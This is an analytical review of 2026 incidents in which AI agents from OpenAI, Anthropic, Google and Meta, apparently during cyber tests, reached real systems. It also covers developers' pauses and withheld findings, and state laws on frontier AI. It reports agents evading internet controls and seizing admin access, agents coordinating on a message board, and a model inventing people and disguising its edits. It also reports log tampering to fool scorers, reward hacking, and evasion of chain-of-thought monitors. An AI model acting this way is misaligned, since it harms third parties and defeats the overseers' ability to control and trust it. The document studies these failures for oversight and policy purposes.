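- **12 May:** During a training run, an agent left a note on an internal system asking other agents for a missing file. Other agents found such notes and added their own, which created the first message board.
- **26 May:** Agents reached the internet without permission. Around the same time, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and cases of forbidden internet access. That month, agents also used Hugging Face credentials that other people had accidentally exposed.
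- **27 June:** A monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using a message board, but on-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop.
- **4–5 July:** Heavy agent activity knocked the internal system offline. Responders found that agents had taken administrator control of it, so they revoked the agents' access and later rebuilt the system.
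- **7 July:** OpenAI resumed its cyber tests. By the next day, agents were back on the internet and had a new message board.

OpenAI says the leaders who handled the July outage did not know about the message board or understand its significance. But the 27 June responders had identified the board two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. The company had the information it needed but failed to get it to the people deciding whether testing was safe. A better detector would have helped, but it would not have fixed this communication failure. OpenAI already had monitors that read models' chains of thought, but did not run them on these evaluations. It estimates that the current version of these monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach.

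OpenAI has since changed its rules for the most severe alerts. Responders must now pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The company also paused some training and now requires chain-of-thought monitoring when its more capable models use tools in training or evaluations.

### What the reviewers could look at

Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and announced it on 16 July without knowing whose model was responsible. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that Hugging Face reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the day after the announcement, but as a customer worried about its own data. OpenAI connected the attack to its own agents on 20 July and said so publicly on 21 July.

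OpenAI's first announcement left many questions unanswered, and executives at other AI companies pressed it for details. Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) describes OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, avoiding journalists' questions because the investigation was still under way. OpenAI promised a technical report and said the board's Safety and Security Committee was overseeing the review, but its August summary does not include the committee's conclusions.

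The technical report came out on 26 August, along with the longer outside review by Wijk and Cotra of METR and Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. The reviewers spent six days at OpenAI and studied about 1,300 agent transcripts. About 1,200 agents used the board to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files, and roughly 700 of them joined the attack. In a summary under the same title, Greenblatt (2026) estimates that GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for only about 5% of the activity. Most of it came from an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents.

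OpenAI decided what the reviewers could examine and could redact anything that was not already public. Almost all of the reviewers' evidence came from 7 to 13 July, as Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) also notes. They did not assess the May message boards, the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, or OpenAI's own investigation. A commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior* objects that no other industry would call such a review independent.

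That objection is fair about OpenAI's management, because the reviewers could not ask why the company missed the warnings, but it is weaker about the agents' behaviour. After the reviewers pointed out gaps in the data, OpenAI invited them back twice to see more. They state that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions except where noted. They also admit they worried that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in, and that this worry affected some of their editing decisions.

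### Anthropic's search through its own tests

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to begin checking its own records on 23 July. Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations that day and found three incidents the next day. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that it searched 141,006 test runs, six of which had reached real organisations' systems.

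Six runs out of 141,006 is about 1 in 23,500. Many runs may have offered no reachable target or no reason to look for one, so this rate doesn't measure how often the models held back when they had both the opportunity and a reason to break in. All six took place in an environment run by Irregular, a security firm that builds hacking tests for AI companies. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected.

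In four runs of one test, Claude Opus 4.7 could not reach its fictional target and attacked a real company with the same name. It obtained credentials and access to several hundred rows of the company's data. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a public repository, where 15 real systems downloaded and ran it within about an hour. One of them belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials from that system to get further into the company's infrastructure. An internal research model scanned roughly 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped when it determined that the company was not part of the exercise.

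While gathering transcripts for METR in August, Anthropic came across a set that its first search had missed, and found a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. That model broke into outside systems after trying and failing to abort its task. Anthropic then widened its search beyond cyber tests, scanning about 481 million transcripts. An automated first pass flagged 9.2 million, which Claude then reviewed. The scan found the same four incidents and no others as severe.

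None of the organisations that Anthropic reached in July had noticed the intrusions, and Anthropic itself had not noticed the first one for about seven months. This weakens the argument in its August Risk Report that monitors would catch at least one of a misaligned model's harmful actions in time. Anthropic concedes in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that its security work had overlooked evaluations, "and third-party evaluations above all".

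Anthropic now asks outside testers to keep models off the internet by default, check that every task has a solution, and monitor runs as they happen. It also asks testers to tell a model not to use the internet, rather than say it has no internet access, because that may turn out to be false.

### The British test, Meta and Google

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave its agents internet access so that they could download tools as a human attacker would. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of a hacking exercise, using seven models, between 25 and 28 July. In 10 runs, agents took 19 actions against real people or organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these, in 9 of its 43 runs (21%), and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other 2, in 1 of its 35 runs (3%). These percentages are only a rough guide to the models' tendencies, because some agents reused accounts that an earlier agent had left behind.

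In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project. It invented several people and used them to press the project's maintainer to approve the change. When someone publicly challenged the code, the model edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no resulting harm, though it concedes that several cases came close to causing harm.

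Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that the institute had not told the agents what they were forbidden to do online, and that OpenAI complained that each side's expectations for how the tests would run were unclear. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reports that Anthropic later kept its next model, Mythos 5.1, out of the institute's pre-release testing. Whatever Anthropic's reason, the government institute lost early access soon after finding behaviour that the company's own checks had not predicted.

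Meta revealed much less. It confirmed that a model had exploited a flaw in another company's service after a misconfiguration by Irregular gave the model internet access. The Star's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) identifies the model as Muse Spark 1.1, citing the technology news site The Information. Irregular told Reuters that this was the same problem Anthropic had already disclosed. On NPR, in *Meta AI breaches external firm during security testing sandbox error*, Huo (2026) called Meta's statement very brief and vague.

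Google's case also involved Irregular. In May, Gemini models got onto the internet during one of Irregular's tests and broke into three companies' systems, reportedly without retrieving any information, according to *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry* (Kerns, 2026).

Irregular's test environment was much of the common cause of the Anthropic, Meta and Google cases, so they are not separate evidence of poor security at three developers. They are better evidence about how models behave, because systems from all three companies attacked real targets when they could.

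### Who disclosed what, and when

| Case | When it happened | When it became public | Who brought it to light | Who was told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 16 July (Hugging Face), 21 July (OpenAI) | Hugging Face found the intrusion; OpenAI identified its own models | Hugging Face on 20 July, and owners of other affected services |
| Anthropic, first three incidents | From April | 30 July | Anthropic, after OpenAI's disclosure | Irregular and the organisations it could reach, on 27 July |
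| Anthropic, fourth incident | January | September | Anthropic, while preparing records for METR | The affected parties |
| AI Security Institute | 25–28 July | 4 August | The institute's security monitoring | GitHub, affected users and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre |
| Meta | Unclear | 5 or 6 August | The Information; Meta then confirmed it | Unclear |
| Google | May | 18 September | *The Wall Street Journal*; Google then confirmed it | Unclear |

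Anthropic and the British institute each went public about a week after discovering their incidents. OpenAI went public even sooner after making the connection, but this was eight weeks after the first unauthorised internet access in May. The institute's same-day briefing of the National Cyber Security Centre, reported by Out-Law, is the clearest example of prompt notice to a government.

Sources differ on when Meta disclosed the incident. Fortune (2026) reports that Meta confirmed it after The Information broke the story on 6 August, but Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) dates the disclosure to 5 August in a letter to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. In the letter, she also questions the company's containment and monitoring.

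*Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) points out that Google was one of the last major developers to disclose such a case. Google did so only after the *Journal* asked about it. TechSpot's *Gemini hacked three companies during security tests* (2026) accuses the company of keeping quiet for months. If Google learned of the breaches in May, it waited about four months to disclose them. If it learned of them only after Anthropic alerted Irregular on 27 July, it waited less than eight weeks, but by then three other developers had disclosed their own cases and Anthropic had publicly urged its rivals to search their records.

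Openness can also serve a company's interests. OpenAI's first announcement referred to "state-of-the-art cyber capabilities". In Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa*, the security expert Marcus Hutchins called it publicity first and an admission second. A desire for publicity may explain some of the wording, but it does not explain the later technical report, which exposed the decision to let the June run continue.

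Governments did not want to leave disclosure to the companies. Australia's prime minister said OpenAI took too long, and the US Senate held a hearing on 30 September. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran had already introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July, citing the Hugging Face attack as an example of the danger. The bill would require large developers to be able to shut down their most powerful models if the Secretary of Homeland Security ordered it. But *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* notes that the bill's reporting duty covers only events outside "red-teaming or other structured testing". The attack happened during structured testing, so the bill would probably not have required OpenAI to report it.

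METR wants companies to log all such misbehaviour and let independent researchers investigate the most serious cases, as The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports. A shared log would also make cases like Google's easier to find without relying on newspaper reports.

### Security lapses or misaligned models?

Anthropic first described its incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. The models were instructed to hack, the filters were off, and internet access had been left on. Anthropic still believes that none of its four incidents would have happened in a properly isolated environment. OpenAI found that its research model's tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with ChatGPT's usual instructions and tools.

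A well-behaved model should stop when it sees that a target is real and that nobody has authorised the attack. By September, Anthropic had concluded that its models had two faults: they interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on, and they were willing to risk harm to finish a task. It based this conclusion partly on rerunning the models from various points in each incident with altered evidence. The results differed a good deal between models.

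- **Opus 4.7** recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise. When researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, it went ahead much less often. Better instructions might have prevented most of the damage.
- **The internal research model** stopped by itself in the real incident. In most reruns it continued, so its good behaviour may have been luck.
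- **Mythos 5** wrote early on that publishing the package would be "NOT okay" on the real internet, then reasoned that it was in a simulation. Making it clearer that the systems were real barely changed what it did. It stood down only when the evidence was unambiguous.

The case for misalignment is strongest for Mythos 5 and for OpenAI's agents. OpenAI's agents got around controls meant to keep them off the internet, rather than being connected to it by accident. Wijk and colleagues found that agents recognised the attack as out of scope and unethical, yet of the 533 that had been on the board for at least four hours beforehand, more than 90% quickly joined in. Some refused, and a few tried to stop others from moving private data. OpenAI found in its own analysis that cheating and unauthorised communication had become more common during training that contributed to the research model, and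 that training had rewarded some of the cheating.

Neither company found a model pursuing a larger goal of its own. OpenAI's agents tried to tamper with records of their actions, but mostly to fool the automated scorer, and reviewers only rarely saw signs that the agents intended to deceive people. Anthropic reports no attempt at concealment in its four incidents, but that finding does not cover the British test, in which Mythos 5 invented people and disguised its earlier activity. AISI has not determined how far the agent believed the scenario was fictional. It also found similar behaviour in some runs where the agent had the instructions it needed to solve the task properly, so impossible tasks cannot fully explain it.

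Google and Meta have published too little for outsiders to judge their models. In *Google AI models broke out of sandbox, hacked three companies*, Kitson (2026) reports that Heather Adkins, Google's vice president of security engineering, said Gemini had guessed its way into websites "it thought were part of the test". Anthropic made a similar claim about Claude in July. After a closer analysis, it said it had relied too heavily on what the model had written about its own beliefs, so Google's explanation needs the same scrutiny.

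People who accept that the models were misaligned still disagree about how alarming this is. *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, written by a reviewer, calls the attack a major warning shot and possibly the last one before something worse. *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem* criticises OpenAI for treating the problem as mostly mundane. OpenAI is going beyond security fixes, though, by also training models to stop when a task is broken and to distrust instructions from other agents.

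Some evidence suggests that training matters. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 environments in which cheating could earn rewards. In simulations, that model broke out of its test environment and attacked outside systems, while Anthropic's released models did not behave as badly. However, Anthropic could not find a single cause for what Mythos 5 did.

Anthropic's newer models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, took severely harmful actions in about 30% of runs in a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, compared with roughly 80% for Mythos 5. The newer models did so only after correctly stating that their surroundings were simulated, so the 30% figure may overstate what they would do to a real target. Monitoring may not catch every such action. Anthropic's new live monitors reliably block them, but a monitor that reads models' reasoning after the fact missed the Mythos 5 incident because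 it accepted the model's argument that nothing was real.

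## Decisions to withhold models, delay training and restrict findings

In 2026, frontier developers held back some models, training runs and findings when they judged the risk too high. Anthropic did not release one model generally because of its hacking ability, and later delayed training another. OpenAI stopped training twice and held back a release. Both companies withheld findings about weaknesses in encryption. Their safety frameworks did not clearly require any of these decisions, so the companies mostly chose for themselves when to hold back and for how long.

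| Decision | Did the framework require it? | Known cost | Who could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic restricts Mythos Preview (April) | No | About two months of general sales | Organisations with access; others only from public evidence |
| OpenAI pauses training (July, September) | Arguably in September | Two weeks of training in July | Mainly OpenAI |
| OpenAI holds back GPT-6.1 Astra (September) | Not clearly | Two to seven weeks without a new flagship model | Mainly OpenAI |
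| Anthropic delays training and pauses releases (November) | No | At least six weeks, lost sales, and the transfer of over 100 staff | Possibly the evaluators embedded in the company |
| Both restrict cryptographic findings (December) | No | A faster change of their own encryption | The US government |

### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic held back a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, because of its hacking ability, as Parekh (2026) recounts in *AI*. It gave selected organisations access through Project Glasswing so that they could secure their own software. Anthropic's policy did not require it to hold the model back, because none of the policy's four capability thresholds concerns cyberattacks.

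The announcement also advertised the model, which gave outsiders a reason to doubt Anthropic's claims. Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). It found a real jump in the ability to turn software flaws into working attacks, about seven months ahead of the earlier trend, but an unclear practical gain in finding flaws. Attackers need both skills, while defenders benefit mostly from finding flaws. The review therefore supports Anthropic's decision to withhold the model more than the hope that Glasswing would give defenders a large advantage.

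The record of repairs is also discouraging. The security firm VulnCheck examined Anthropic's public ledger of flaws found by AI and counted 217 marked as fixed and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). That is a repair rate of about 4%, though some of the reports may have been recent and many of the flaws may be minor. Somebody has to confirm each report, write a repair and get users to install it. A better hacking model does not necessarily speed up those steps, so a head start helps defenders only to the extent that they can complete them before it ends.

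The head start lasted about two months, until Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use on 9 June. Its safeguards sent some requests to a weaker model, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026). If Epoch's estimate is right, a developer following the old trend would have needed about seven months to match Mythos Preview's skill at exploiting flaws. Selling a comparable model after two months was defensible only if the safeguards worked. Parekh reports that a claimed jailbreak of Mythos, also in June, led the US government to block foreign access to Anthropic's top models, so the company did not have final control over who could use them.

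### OpenAI's pauses and the delay of GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI stopped training for two weeks in late July after its agents broke into Hugging Face. On 26 September it announced a second pause, this time covering its most capable models, until it had more safeguards and better alignment. Six days earlier, an agent had escaped its test environment through a DNS resolver, a service that looks up the network addresses of websites. OpenAI had also just disclosed dozens of cases in which agents sent internal data to outside sites, including 53 images that ChatGPT users had uploaded.

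OpenAI's monitoring flagged the September escape within 15 minutes, a great improvement on the spring, when agents had reached the internet weeks before anyone stopped the tests. But staff took two and a half hours to halt the training by hand. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI had set a 30-minute limit for its most severe alerts. If the September alert was in that category, staff exceeded the limit by about two hours.

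The July pause looks voluntary, because OpenAI had not yet classed any model as Critical, the level at which its framework requires adequate safeguards during development. By September it had classed GPT-6 Astra as Critical for cyberattacks. An agent escaping its test environment is good evidence that the safeguards are inadequate, so the framework arguably did require the second pause if the models in training were also Critical. But the framework never defined "adequate", so OpenAI could decide for itself when it had to stop and when it could resume.

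Anthropic had paused some of its training by 1 September, after Claude took unauthorised actions. Mills and Sabin (2026) note that the company had earlier said it would not need to pause if its guardrails were followed. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded an AI standards nonprofit, told Fortune (2026) that such changes of pace were a good first step. He wanted slowdowns to be predictable and verifiable across the industry, and said serious preventive controls still seemed to be missing. OpenAI's second pause, less than a month later, supports his view.

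On 28 September OpenAI also delayed GPT-6.1 Astra. Ortutay, in *A timeline of developments in AI safety*, reports that OpenAI's own researchers had raised safety concerns. Kanchwala (2026), in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*, reports that the model was much better at completing tasks but did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, which tested whether it stayed within the scope users had authorised and whether it accurately reported what it had done. The delay is one of the clearest cases in which a test result changed a release. It seems to have been a matter of judgement, because OpenAI's framework sets thresholds for dangerous abilities, not for this kind of behaviour.

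OpenAI had expected to put GPT-6.1 Astra into its products in October. The next Astra model it released was GPT-6.2, whose system card is dated 17 November, so customers waited between two and seven weeks longer for a new flagship. According to the system card, as Mowshowitz (2026) relays in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the new model behaved about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations but was more likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports. It also showed more signs of recognising tests, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its chain of thought.

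OpenAI seems to have reversed part of the decline that stopped GPT-6.1, but GPT-6.2 still had a problem with honest reporting, one of the two areas of concern in September. Mowshowitz argues that equal scores mean OpenAI is losing ground, because tests become more misleading as models learn to recognise them. That seems right for the alignment scores, given the system card's findings about test recognition. If so, GPT-6.1's poor results may also have been more informative than GPT-6.2's better ones.

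### Calls for the whole industry to slow down

A week after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, more than 1,100 employees of frontier developers published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), an open letter that had 1,386 signatures by September. The signatories warned that automated AI research could push capabilities beyond what people can understand or control, and that each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools needed for a deliberate slowdown, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

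Dario Amodei signed, as did chief scientists and co-founders of several companies. The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026) lists the objections that followed: regulatory capture, virtue signalling, naivety about China, and companies asking Washington to stop work they could stop themselves. The last objection is strongest against people who run companies, such as Amodei, because they can halt a training run and an engineer who signed cannot. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) gives the usual reply in its title, which is that each company may prefer a general slowdown and still lose by going first. But OpenAI had just paused on its own for two weeks, so competition evidently does not prevent short pauses, though it may well prevent long ones.

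Amodei went further in September in an essay called *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed three steps:

1. Companies admit outside evaluators who have roughly the access of an employee.
2. Democratic governments and industry together govern the pace of AI.
3. The United States seeks safety coordination with China while keeping its export controls.

Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for others, and by the end of November it had embedded staff from METR, SecureBio and Accenture, as Johnson (2026) reports in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*. The other two steps depend on governments. Amodei argued that even an extra year or two before critical capabilities arrive could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong, which gives a standard for judging what Anthropic did next.

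### Anthropic's November measures

On 30 November Amodei published a second essay, which combined proposals for legislation with several measures that Anthropic had adopted by itself. News coverage often ran these together, although they affect different models:

- **Training:** Anthropic put off pretraining its next model, the long first stage in which a model learns from a vast body of data, from November to January.
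- **Release:** it paused general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters met a higher standard.
- **Internal use:** it had limited its staff's use of one frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring.
- **Research:** for 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model to improve the capabilities of future ones. It calls this an experiment.

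Amodei attributed the six-week training delay to a decision to require better alignment and better security for the model's weights, not to any incident. He said the delay could last longer if progress by January was unsatisfactory. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him calling six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

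Anthropic's policy did not require the delay. Earlier that month the company had declared it met the automated-research threshold, which activates its two conditional promises to delay. Neither applied, because by Amodei's own account Anthropic's lead is short, and its rivals have not all shown that their models are safe. Anthropic therefore held back while facing a close rival with uncertain safeguards, which is roughly the situation for which its policy contains no promise to delay. This counts in the company's favour, but it also means the policy would not stop it from ending the delay early.

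The cost is hard to estimate. Anthropic gave up sales from the models it did not launch. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others from the teams that build its models. The shares rose about 7% when the market opened, so investors did not seem worried. The rise is some evidence against Karnofsky's prediction that a lone pause would help Anthropic's rivals raise money, but only for a short delay. It may also have been partly due to rumours that weekend that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in breaking encryption.

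Anthropic was also under pressure from former allies. Days before its shares began trading on 19 November, a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety declared that it was not a safe AI developer. On the first day of trading, more than 100 protesters outside the company's headquarters demanded a ban on recursive self-improvement, the use of AI models to build more capable successors. This pressure gave the company a reason to announce its measures prominently, though it doesn't make them insincere.

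Outsiders cannot easily tell whether the delay was real. A commenter under StanislavKrym's post asks whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining one generation of models and would have spent those weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another replies that an insider would reveal it if the delay were fake. The embedded evaluators could determine whether it was real if Anthropic let them see how it was using its chips and publish what they found, but Anthropic had dropped a similar check during METR's autumn assessment.

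### How much time the delays buy

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated how much these measures would delay more dangerous AI. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, puts the median effect of the six-week training delay at two to three days. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the group's model to estimate how much waiting periods would delay superintelligence. Amodei wants the law to require a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, while Anthropic is trying one of 14 days.

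| Measure | What it postpones | Estimated delay | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six-week pretraining delay | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | Superintelligence | 37 days | Gould and Bostock |
| 60- to 90-day wait | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months | Lifland |
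| 60- to 90-day wait | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | 3.5–5 months | Lifland |
| 60-day wait | Superintelligence | 126 days | Gould and Bostock |

The first figure is so small mainly because the forecast assumes that Anthropic's other research continues. If a company delays a training run from the start of December to mid-January, its researchers have six more weeks to improve their methods, and they can use the idle chips for other experiments. The model arrives later but is better, so the company ends up almost where it would have been without the delay. By this estimate, the postponement sets the company back by only 5% to 7% of the six weeks.

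A waiting period does more because it slows the research itself with each new model. However, researchers can keep working with the best model they already have, which is only slightly behind. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) optimistically assumes that six more generations of Claude will come between the start of runaway self-improvement and much more dangerous systems. Six full waits would total 84 days, but the actual delay would probably be shorter because research continues during each wait.

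All these estimates are very uncertain. Lifland thinks two to three days is slightly too low. The waiting-period estimates are probably too high for what Anthropic has promised, because they assume that the wait continues throughout the period of rapid progress. For the longer wait, Lifland also assumes that it begins in January 2027 and covers every incremental improvement, whereas Anthropic's experiment covers only models that advance the frontier.

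The estimates also come from one group's modelling, so they are not independent of one another. That group expects very fast progress. In November, its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecast that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive during 2027 unless somebody deliberately slowed progress. The forecast relied partly on METR's estimate of Anthropic's acceleration. If the group is wrong about the speed, the estimated delays could change a lot, but they would have to be wrong by a very large factor for the November measures to gain the year or two that Amodei hoped for.

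Amodei's stated purpose for the training delay, however, was to have better security and alignment in place before the next model existed. If an extra six weeks lets Anthropic prevent the theft of that model, the delay was worthwhile even if dangerous capabilities arrive almost as soon as they would have without it. So it makes more sense to judge the delay by what Anthropic finished in those weeks, but the company has not published a test of that.

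Lifland also thinks the 14-day wait is useful as practice. A company that tries it must decide which models count, which research is off limits and how to enforce the rule on its own staff, and a regulator would need the same answers. The wait is the kind of tool the July letter asked for. Amodei makes a related argument that one company's example can influence others. Anthropic asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice attracted them, and he says those companies then almost always take more interest in the practice.

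A precedent works this way only if others can see that the company kept to it. Rivals and regulators would learn much more from a published log of when Anthropic finished each model and first used it for capabilities research than from the announcement. Lifland supports the wait but thinks the whole programme is far too weak. He wants AI research paused as soon as possible while the US negotiates an international slowdown with China. Amodei calls a halt "infeasible and undesirable", partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build advanced AI first.

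### Undisclosed weaknesses in encryption

On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) jointly announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had independently discovered flaws in some of the encryption methods that secure the internet. The flaws are mathematical, so users have to switch to a different method rather than just repair the software. The US standards for post-quantum cryptography, which is meant to withstand quantum computers, use different mathematics, and the companies say the flaws do not affect those standards.

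The US government had already referred to the findings in two notices on 2 December. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) reports that in one notice, three federal agencies, including the National Security Agency (NSA), saw no immediate and widespread threat, while the other, from the NSA alone, described a significant threat to systems protecting sensitive information. Both assessments can be true, because a spy agency might make the effort to break a state secret long before criminals could attack ordinary bank customers. But the notices alarmed markets, and *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes officials and the companies coordinating their statements to calm people down.

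The companies say they reported the weaknesses promptly and consulted the government on what to disclose and when. They restricted access to the findings and will not publish their methods or the exact dates of discovery. They are adding safeguards to stop their models from helping anyone develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. Both plan to move their own systems to post-quantum encryption by the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they previously intended.

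The capability thresholds in both frameworks specify what a company should do once a model has a dangerous ability, but not what it should do with knowledge its researchers have gained by using that ability. The companies followed something close to normal practice in computer security, where the discoverer warns those who can respond before telling the public. The delay between the two will be unusually long in this case, because much of the internet has to change its encryption before the details become harmless.

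According to a summary on the news site Digg, the *New York Times* reported that the NSA had asked both companies to pause their cryptography research and limit further work to a small team coordinating with the agency. The joint statement does not mention such a request or announce a pause. It cites the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, who argues that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries.

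This case gives Goldwasser's argument some support, because two companies working separately found weaknesses within months, which suggests that a third could too. There is still reason to go slowly, since every further finding is another secret that an employee could leak or a hacker could steal, and defenders already have enough warning to begin changing their encryption. More research would help defenders most by showing which systems to change first, but only if the companies shared that result.

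The companies have not yet named any affected algorithm. Naming one would help defenders set priorities but also tell attackers where to look, so withholding the names is reasonable for now. However, the public cannot check the companies' claim that there is no immediate threat. Days earlier, Anthropic had published separate results on lattice cryptography, the basis of the main post-quantum standards, so a panel of outside cryptographers could read the papers and confirm that the standards still held. For the undisclosed weaknesses, a bank has to rely on the government's general advice to switch as soon as it can.

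## State laws that turned voluntary frameworks into duties

Since January 2026, California has required the largest frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. New York and Illinois have passed similar laws that take effect in January 2027. All three laws hold a company to what it promises in its own framework instead of setting a safety standard, so a company with a vaguer framework can comply more easily. The Massachusetts Senate has passed a proposal that would also have outside experts judge how dangerous the models are.

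The three laws came after a stricter Californian bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024. The table gives each law's main terms. The figure of 10²⁶ operations measures the computing power used to train a model, counted in calculations.

| | SB 1047 (California) | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) | SB 315 (Illinois) | Massachusetts proposal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
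| Takes effect | Never (vetoed) | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audits from 1 January 2028 | Audits and evaluations from 1 January 2027, if it becomes law |
| Who is covered | Developers of models that took over 10²⁶ operations and $100 million to train | Developers of models that took over 10²⁶ operations; most duties apply only above $500 million in annual revenue | Same as SB 53 | Same as SB 53 | Large frontier developers |
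| What they publish | Redacted safety records | Framework; report on each new model | Framework; report on each new model | Framework; report on each new model; audit report | Risk report every 180 days; audit report; evaluators' reports |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 | 72 hours, or 24 | Not in the evaluation amendment |
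| Highest penalty | 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training, then 30% | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | Not in the evaluation amendment |
| Outside checks | Audit of compliance | None | None | Annual audit of compliance | Annual audit of compliance; evaluation of the risks at least every 120 days |

### From SB 1047 to SB 53

SB 1047 would have regulated what companies did as well as what they published. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis of the later bill, explains that before training a model, developers would have needed a way to shut it down completely. SB 1047 would also have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk. For a model trained with $100 million of computing power, the fine could have reached $10 million for a first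 offence and $30 million for a repeat.

Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed the bill, as did the senior congressional Democrats Nancy Pelosi and Zoe Lofgren, according to a magazine article reproduced on Longterm Wiki. Anthropic gave it lukewarm support in a letter to Newsom that August, saying the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks.

In his veto message, Newsom objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public a false sense of security while smaller ones became just as dangerous. He also objected that it applied strict rules to a large model's most basic functions, whether or not the model was used in a risky setting. The first objection is reasonable, but it applies equally to SB 53, which he signed a year later and which covers models of the same size and reserves most of its duties for companies with high revenue.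 He therefore probably vetoed the earlier bill more because of what it required of companies than because of which models it covered.

After the veto, Newsom commissioned a report from a group of experts, and State Senator Scott Wiener, who had written SB 1047, built SB 53 around some of its recommendations. Legislators then narrowed the new bill to meet opponents' concerns. Among other changes, they:

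- dropped independent audits, which would have started in 2030
- cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million
- let companies submit their assessments of internal use confidentially instead of publishing them
- removed contractors, such as outside red-teamers, from the whistleblower protections
- limited some kinds of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm.

The last change matters for cases like OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face. The law, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), lists four kinds of critical safety incident. Three involve death, injury or a catastrophe that has already happened. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Deception during tests designed to bring it out does not count. OpenAI's agents got around controls, but reviewers rarely saw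 signs that the agents meant to deceive people, so it is doubtful that the company had to report the attack.

A broader definition of an incident could have given the state an early warning. An OpenAI team noticed the agents' forbidden internet access around 26 May. If that had counted as an incident, the 15-day deadline would have fallen around 10 June, a month before the attack.

### Holding a company to its own words

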